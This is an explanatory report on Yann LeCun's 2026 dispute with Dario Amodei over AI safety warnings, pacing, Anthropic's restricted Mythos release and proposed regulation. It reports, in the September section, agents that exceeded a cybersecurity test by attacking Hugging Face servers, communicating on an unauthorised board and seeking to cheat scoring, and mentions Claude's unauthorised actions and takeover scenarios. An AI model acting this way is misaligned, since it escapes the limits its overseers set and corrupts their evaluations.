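# Yann LeCun's October 2026 criticism of Anthropic's safety warnings

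## Who are LeCun and Amodei, and what was the argument about by October 2026?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. Amodei thinks that AI could do catastrophic harm within years and that companies should improve it more slowly. LeCun thinks such fears are badly overblown. In Seoul in October 2026, he criticised Amodei over the release of advanced models and asked whether safety warnings can justify restrictions that benefit powerful companies. The month before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction, and the heads of several AI companies had publicly supported a slowdown.

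### The two men

LeCun has a doctorate from the Sorbonne, held research posts at AT&T and NEC, and joined New York University in 2003, where he is still a professor. In 2013 he went to Meta, where he became the founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and later chief AI scientist, according to his World Economic Forum profile. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of a vast number of connections in a network. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about where the technology is going. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a *Fortune* interview, that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not. Because the three winners disagree, their prize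 is little help in deciding who is right.

LeCun has since left Meta and is the founder and executive chairman of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes it as a Paris company that builds world models for industry. A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how a situation will change after an action. LeCun therefore has his own investors and a different kind of AI to sell, which is relevant when he talks about other people's motives.

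Amodei began as a biologist. He recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research, and that by 2016 he was also working on its risks. He then worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him why he had left, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he spoke of distrust and dishonesty. In 2021 he launched Anthropic with several others, including his sister Daniela, who is now its president.

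Anthropic's position has always been awkward to defend, because the company builds the technology it warns about. Amodei answers that someone, possibly an authoritarian state, will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company that succeeds commercially can push its rivals to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

### Some terms

Claude and ChatGPT are both built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text. Given "the capital of France is", an LLM rates "Paris" as a very likely next word. A great deal of further training turns the model into a chatbot. Developers also build AI agents on these models. An agent carries out tasks by using software tools, for example by reading a bug report, changing the code and running the tests.

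A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For example, GPT-6 Astra was one when OpenAI released it in September 2026.

Training an AI model produces an enormous file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. If the company publishes the file, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta did this with its Llama models while LeCun worked there. Claude is a closed model, which users can reach only through a service where Anthropic can watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

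A restricted release means giving a finished model only to selected users, or holding it back altogether. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back Astra for a while to strengthen its safeguards. Pacing is broader and means deliberately slowing the training or release of more capable models. For example, a company that could start training its next model in October might wait until December and spend the two months testing and repairing its current one. A company can restrict a release without pacing if it keeps the model in-house and continues training the next one at full speed.

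### September 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"…빅테크 덮친 'AI 속도조절' 딜레마* (오 and 윤, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that about 700 agents went beyond the task and attacked the site's servers. The agents exchanged information on a message board they had no permission to use and looked for ways to cheat the scoring. Also in July, about 1,400 AI researchers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to prepare ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

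Jacob Coxon made AI risk a subject of general conversation, which neither event had done. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September, US time, he announced on the social network X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

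Coxon's thread went well beyond that line. The fullest account is in Korean, in 채 (2026), *AI 때문에 2030년까지 인류 멸종 가능성" 경고하며 앤트로픽 퇴사... 일파만파*. Coxon expected systems that could soon hack anything, transform whole fields overnight and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030, that this is not a marketing show, and that senior staff tone it down for the press while admitting their fear in private. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well and were stuck in a race to get there first. He was fairly hopeful about a way out, because he thought the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents had served as warning shots and made an agreement between the American laboratories more realistic, perhaps even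 a temporary halt to improving the models.

Coxon accepted that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, so he was not accusing the company of fraud. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint was that the work could not stand up to the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not be making a decision of this kind alone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he also gave up his equity in Anthropic in order to leave. That is decent evidence that he means what he says, though it has no bearing on whether he is right.

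The reply that did the most to keep the story going came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

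Hubinger made clear that the number was his personal estimate, not a company forecast. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to compute such a probability, so it can only be a judgement. His judgement is informed, because his team's job is to find out where Anthropic's alignment methods fail, but looking for failures every day may also lead him to expect them. The estimate was about future systems, but he judged current models to be low-risk, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. He stayed in his job, although 오 and 윤 say he resigned along with Coxon.

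Other researchers had quit over safety before, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the audience had changed more than the message. After the Hugging Face incident and some striking AI results in mathematics, people outside the industry were ready to listen, and fear is the simplest story to pass on. He also points out that some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that reached the public. The strong public reaction is therefore poor evidence of how serious the danger is.

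### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that more capable agents behaving equally badly could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

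That last step is an extrapolation, and the essay's urgency depends on it. A reader who expects agents to stay about as capable as they were in July, or who thinks better containment would have stopped them, will not conclude from a nearly harmless incident that the whole industry should slow down.

Amodei was careful about what he was asking for. Pacing, in his sense, does not mean a halt to training or to technical progress. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps:

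- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

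According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked the possible agreements under the last step by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which he compared to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

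He also addressed the objection that he had not supported a pause when people proposed one in 2023. He answered that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show what can go wrong, he argued, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

Amodei changed his mind more recently, however, about slowing AI down. In January 2026 he published a 19,000-word essay that, in Semafor's summary, warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. He already described AI as an existential risk, but he thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats his position in September as a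 reversal and calls the measures that Anthropic took on by itself modest. Amodei still worried about autocracies, but the plan left them to its third step, so that problem did not have to be solved first.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei the same day and said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access. He added that pacing had been a main topic inside his company for weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the idea. President Trump did not, and on 13 September he complained that negative forces were playing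 up things they should leave alone.

Not everyone in the industry agreed. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected that the people warning of it had other motives. In an interview with Forlini published on 1 October, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. He called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and attributed them to poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated computing environments that should have contained the agents. He also called Amodei "deluded" and blamed effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, for what he described as paranoia inside the laboratories. Amodei denies being an adherent, and even if he were one, that would not settle whether his warnings are correct.

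### Danger, authority and gain

How dangerous AI is, who should decide on limits, and who gains from those limits are separate questions. A view on one does not commit anyone to a view on the others, but people in this dispute often answer one question with evidence about another.

Coxon, Amodei and Altman disagree about authority, and a better estimate of the risk would not resolve that. Coxon and Amodei both think the danger is extreme. Coxon concludes that private companies have no right to take the gamble. Amodei wants his company to keep building, with outside evaluators in the office and governments helping the firms coordinate. He asked Washington for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety legally. Altman, who also sides with Amodei on the danger, said he would welcome federal standards but saw no need to wait for a new law or an exemption.

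Within hours of Amodei's essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power with Anthropic, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The criticism has some basis in the essay. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is more attractive to a company near the front than to one trying to catch up. Anthropic's interest in the warning is a reason to check it against other evidence, but it does not show that the warning is false.

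Huang said in effect that there is no risk, so the people who warn of it must be after something. On 1 October LeCun made a charge of delusion, which does not fit easily with Huang's because a schemer would not believe his own warnings. LeCun also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to square with the idea that companies issue such warnings because they are profitable.

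## What did LeCun say in Seoul?

LeCun went to Seoul to talk about industrial AI at the Global AI Leaders Seoul Dialogue, held at the Westin Josun hotel on Monday 12 October 2026, a day before a larger industrial AI conference in Tokyo. Anthropic was not the event's subject. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he spent much of his time arguing for world models and for Korea as a place to develop them. He said language had turned out to be easy for machines, unlike the real world. No robot can yet do what a 10-year-old can do without training, he said, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

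Christopher Nguyen, who runs the company Aitomatic, sat on the same panel. He is the chief architect of Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a large model on data from many countries and companies without moving the data to a central server. LeCun is the project's chief science adviser, so he came to Seoul with two alternatives to Anthropic's way of building AI, his own company's and Tapestry's.

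박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking to the press, opposed slowing AI development and dismissed the fear of AI escaping human control. 박 mentions Amodei and Altman to explain the debate but does not quote LeCun on either.

LeCun criticized Amodei in an interview during the visit. *The Chosun Daily* published its story on 12 October under the headline "Yann LeCun Calls AI Slowdown Anti-Enlightenment". LeCun asked whom the restrictions benefit and argued that safety should come from engineering, not from limits on development or access. This is a secondhand summary, so its exact wording may not be reliable. His own words about Amodei's motives come from other occasions, before and after Seoul.

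### The argument

Taken together, the interview and the press session make an argument with four claims:

1. Safety warnings can serve to justify restrictions that favour powerful companies. (This comes from the interview, and the next two come from the press session.)
2. Today's AI cannot take over. LeCun called the idea science fiction and said current systems are not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, they only replay knowledge that people have already built up.
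3. Progress is gradual. AI improves bit by bit in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people.
4. Safety is a matter of engineering and standards. Developers can fine-tune an LLM, which means training it further on chosen examples, so that it does not give dangerous answers. With suitable safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets. He made this claim on both occasions.

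The claim about powerful companies may mean only that companies can use warnings to win rules that help them, which is true in almost any industry. Or it may mean that the warnings about AI are not a good reason for limits. LeCun needs the second meaning to reject a slowdown, and it holds only if the danger is small, because a rule can make Anthropic richer and also prevent a disaster.

LeCun's case therefore rests mostly on his claims about takeover and gradual progress, which do not quite answer what Amodei wrote in September. Amodei was worried about agents 6 to 12 months in the future, so saying that current AI is too weak to control humanity does not contradict him. His colleague Hubinger also judges current models to be low-risk. Gradual progress rules out a machine that becomes all-powerful overnight, but Amodei's argument does not depend on one. He fears recursive self-improvement,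 in which each step comes sooner and leaves less time to test the last one.

LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a big concession, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face used software to do it, and companies need software to build the next model. An AI that could not drive a car or tidy a kitchen might still break into a hospital's computers. Robots and self-driving cars provide good evidence for LeCun's view that LLMs understand the physical world badly, and support his decision to build something else, but they are much weaker evidence that LLMs are safe on a network.

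Like LeCun, Amodei supports safety standards, and his plan asks companies to agree on common ones. Amodei also wants to limit the speed of unchecked progress, but LeCun thinks good standards make that unnecessary. Nam quotes LeCun as saying on the panel that if a system cannot predict the consequences of its own actions, there is no assurance that it will act properly or safely. LeCun was arguing for world models, but if he is right that LLM agents predict consequences badly, his point is also a reason to worry about the agents companies already use.

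### Had he said it before?

In June 2023 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). That October, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying". He thought they were attempting regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they govern, for instance by shutting out competitors. He said that if the three succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe.

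He repeated the charge in November 2025. Anthropic had announced that attackers had used Claude in a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and the US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported. He thought companies such as Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Some security specialists also disliked Anthropic's report. One consultant complained that it gave defenders no technical clues for recognising the attack. That is a fair criticism of the report's usefulness, but it does not show why Anthropic published it.

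By June 2026 the accusation had become more specific. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes LeCun as saying at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". (People in AI often say "open source" when they mean open weights.) Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that at the same fair he condemned the US government for blocking foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5, and spoke of "mediaeval practices". That is an odd example for his wider case, because Washington was restricting Anthropic's own products and the company lost possible customers.

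The main difference in Seoul was that LeCun was attacking pacing. In 2023 and 2025 he attacked rules that would restrict open models, which could clearly help a company that sells a closed one. Pacing would first restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. To call that regulatory capture, LeCun has to explain how a company gains from a rule that holds back its own next model. One possible explanation is that a slowdown would preserve the current ranking and spare the leaders an expensive race, but his older argument about open models doesn't cover this.

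### The November post

On 22 November, six weeks after Seoul, LeCun made the accusation against Amodei personally, in much harsher words. He was responding on X to a video of Amodei testifying in Congress. According to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), the video came from a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. Amodei had told the senators that a company that controls a model can monitor its use and withdraw access, but has no power over a model released without controls.

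*Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) has the fullest English account. LeCun wrote that ever since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and that the aim was to "stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on Arabic printing and called it "a new form of medieval obscurantism". The phrase described Amodei's position, though the headline applies it to Amodei himself. LeCun also called effective altruism "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself" and claimed that it "basically owns Anthropic".

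Two parts of this can be partly checked. One is the reference to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained while Amodei was its vice-president of research. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a reduced version because it feared that people would use the full one to flood the internet with fake news. 观察者网 gives some evidence that the fear was exaggerated. *New Scientist* said so the next day, and researchers at Cornell later rated the credibility of the model's output out of 10. The full model got 6.91, and a version half its size, which OpenAI had already released, got 6.72.

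So holding back the full model after that release probably achieved very little. Both versions scored fairly well on credibility, so the scores do not show that either was harmless. And people who overestimated a new technology in good faith would have made the same mistake in 2019 as people who planned to outlaw their competitors.

LeCun also claimed that Amodei left OpenAI "because he wasn't going to have control". Amodei told Bloomberg that he left because of distrust and dishonesty. Both could be true, since a person who distrusts his colleagues may well want more control. LeCun was at Meta at the time, so he is not a first-hand witness.

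### Deluded or after control?

LeCun has also long called Amodei deluded. When LeCun still worked at Meta, a user of the social network Threads asked him whether Amodei was a doomer, a hyper or both. "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," LeCun replied. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he saw two possible explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that "only he is enlightened enough to have access to AI".

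In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected companies because it was good at finding security holes in software. LeCun dismissed the alarm over Mythos as "BS from self-delusion", NewsX reported. The same month, he attacked Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Business Today (2026). In May, he said that warnings of mass job losses were making high school students depressed, according to Angelo's *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (2026).

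By 1 October LeCun was again calling Amodei deluded. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant the agenda of effective altruism. As evidence about Amodei he mentioned a family connection. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. That is weak evidence of what Amodei himself believes. Faisal treats the November post as an escalation, because in the interview LeCun called Amodei deluded and in the post he accused him of wanting to control the market. But LeCun had made the accusation about control three years earlier, and he has alternated between the two since.

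In their simplest form, the two charges contradict each other, because someone who is deluded believes what he says, while someone who hypes a danger to get rid of competitors either knows he is exaggerating or doesn't care.

Amodei could be both deluded and seeking control, and LeCun had already combined the two claims in his Threads comment. If Amodei sincerely believes that AI is extremely dangerous and that very few people can be trusted with it, he would seek control because of his delusion. The remark about a messianic cult fits this reading well, since people who want to save humanity from itself are usually sincere. But if Amodei wants control in order to prevent a catastrophe, he is not lying, and commercial gain is at most a side effect. LeCun would then have to give up the charge of being "intellectually dishonest" and most of the suggestion that the warnings are a business tactic.

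Amodei could also be sincere but find the danger easier to believe in because his company may do better if people believe in it. People often reason this way, but it is very hard to establish in a particular case. The same explanation applies just as well to LeCun, whose own company benefits if people think LLMs are a dead end.

There is fairly good evidence that the warnings are sincere. Coxon had no reason to flatter Anthropic after he resigned, but he still wrote that its staff really believe AI could kill everyone. By his own account, Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, about five years before he had a company to protect. Even LeCun's complaint that Amodei has talked this way since GPT-2 supports sincerity, because it means Amodei kept the same view when he changed employers. Dishonesty therefore looks like the weakest of LeCun's explanations, and a sincere belief that also suits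 Anthropic the most plausible.

Amodei's belief is a delusion only if the danger is in fact small, which is what he and LeCun disagree about. Calling it a delusion restates LeCun's conclusion without supporting it.

### Has Amodei answered?

Amodei has apparently not responded to LeCun directly. No reply from him or Anthropic to the Seoul remarks has come to light, and Faisal wrote on 25 November that Amodei had not publicly responded to the post on X. Amodei did publish a statement about control that same day, US time, but it concerned a different accusation. *앤트로픽 CEO "AI에 인간 결정권 넘길 생각 없어"* (이, 2026) reports that he denied wanting to hand human decisions over to AI and criticised rival executives for using slogans about human control while selling products that are hardly any different.

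Amodei has answered other people who questioned his motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which is very close to LeCun's charge. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei publicly rejected the accusation. Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words* (2025) covered his public quarrel with Nvidia's Jensen Huang earlier that year.

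The closest thing to an answer is a statement Amodei made before LeCun's post. On 27 July 2026, he wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Faisal adds that the company wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If that is accurate, LeCun is wrong to say that Amodei has been trying to make open models illegal as such. LeCun could still reply that a test no powerful open model can pass would amount to a ban.

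## Which limits has Anthropic set, and which has it asked governments to set?

Anthropic has kept its strongest models from the general public, slowed some of its own work and asked for laws that would bind the whole industry. In June 2026 the US government also cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. LeCun has criticised measures of each kind and asked who benefits, but the answer differs in each case.

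### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on sale. The general-purpose model was extremely good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software mistakes that an attacker can use to steal data or take over a machine. In Anthropic's tests it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

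The same skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic expected that others would soon have models this capable and that some of them would not be careful, so it gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. The named launch partners were mostly large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, but also the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

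Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Finding them had become easier than confirming each one, telling the software's maintainers and writing a repair, and the people doing that work could not keep up. Attackers can still exploit a vulnerability that a friendly company has found but nobody has repaired, so the head start was less useful than one might think from the total.

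Anthropic widened access in two steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor the conversation, and if a request looks like hacking or risky biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

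The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of what Mythos could do. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such abilities widely once its safeguards were good enough, and it did. Outsiders who were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that switches off a whole class of protections, spent over 1,000 hours looking and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

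The restriction did benefit powerful companies, in that Google and Microsoft could use the model and a small software firm could not. But those two companies maintain software that billions of people use, so a programme meant to repair that software could hardly leave them out. They also sell AI models that compete with Claude, so giving them access would be a strange way for Anthropic to hurt its competitors.

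Another of Fable's limits fits LeCun's suspicion much better. Anthropic built guardrails to stop Fable from helping people develop frontier LLMs. It planned to hide them, so a researcher who asked for help training a model could have received a weaker model's answer without knowing. Anthropic gave up the secrecy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

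Anthropic said it was worried about AI development speeding up. Critics suspected that it did not want its models to help competitors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The critics had a good point. Anthropic had published an essay only days earlier about how much of its own research Claude was doing, and a limit that applies to everyone except Anthropic only partly addresses acceleration.

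### Limits on its own development

Anthropic's main promise to restrain itself was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections that a model at each level would need. The 2025 version required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or nuclear weapon. Another threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher at Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the protections were not ready.

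On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise. It mainly argued that the risk depends on what every frontier company does, so if Anthropic stopped alone, it would fall behind and the world would be no safer. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Futurism, which quoted him, said the change contradicted the company's reason for existing.

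Kaplan's argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on at full speed. But any company in a race can make the same argument, and a promise to pause is only worth something if the company keeps it when pausing hurts the company. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and that the slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide.

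Anthropic then slowed down on its own twice, the first time after Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry attributed the two companies' training pauses to it.

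The second slowdown came after LeCun's visit to Seoul. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November, Amodei announced several measures that are easy to confuse:

- **Training.** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The time is for better protection of the model's weights against theft and for better alignment. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.
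- **General release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. This pause has no fixed end.
- **Use inside the company.** Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. If a model is ready on 1 March, for instance, researchers cannot put it to work on its successor until 15 March.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on training, in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports the 14-day wait. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the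 wait as an experiment and also quotes Amodei on the paused releases.

These measures took nothing away from existing customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model as available to subscribers and developers. The measures did take some research time away from building stronger models. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from that work to projects that included alignment. Anthropic also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it tested the model further. It let evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with employee-like access, as Amodei had promised in September.

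The 14-day wait partly addresses the complaint about Fable, since this time the limit applies to Anthropic's own researchers, but Anthropic can end any of these measures at any time. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project welcomed the measures but thought they did not go far enough.

In February Anthropic argued that slowing down alone was pointless, but in November it slowed down alone. Amodei's explanation is the "race to the top", in which Anthropic gets a reputation for a responsible practice, people choose to work there because of it, and other companies copy the practice to compete for staff. This may work for using outside evaluators, which is fairly cheap. It is less clear that a rival would copy a six-week delay rather than use the time to catch up. Amodei seems to see this problem, since most of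 the essay is about laws.

### The laws it has asked for

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. Amodei explained why in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take, and he thought detailed rules would probably miss the important ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up nearly all the effort. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. In 2025 the company supported a narrower California bill, SB 53. It also backed the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

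SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and uses two size thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a plan, but they must still publish basic information about a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A university group or start-up that trains an ordinary model has no duties under the law. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model, and it treats open and closed models alike. It is therefore a poor example of a rule that shuts out small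 competitors.

Amodei asked for much more in the June essay, because he thought the risks had now arrived. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted a system like the one run by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
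- biological weapons
- loss of control over the AI
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release. Amodei wanted this power to cover only those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism. He also asked for strong security for model weights and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

LeCun compared AI with aviation too, in his remark about jets in Seoul. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it. If LeCun stands by his comparison, he should find it hard to object to testing before release in principle, although he could still object to the details.

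Amodei went further still in his November essay, proposing five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the tests would be mandatory and that government agencies or organisations they license would carry them out.

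Amodei described two ways the government could do the pacing. It could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying a more capable model until their safety measures have caught up. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to invent better safety measures. A company that solved its safety problems in a month could then go ahead, whereas a limit on computing power would still hold it back.

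Amodei also took two positions that a company seeking legal protection would probably have avoided. He wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, so states could set stricter rules, and that a company which obeys the law should still be liable if it carelessly causes harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. The law could still help Anthropic in other ways, but the company would have to follow up to 50 sets of state rules and could still be sued.

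### Did Anthropic ever ask for a ban on open weights?

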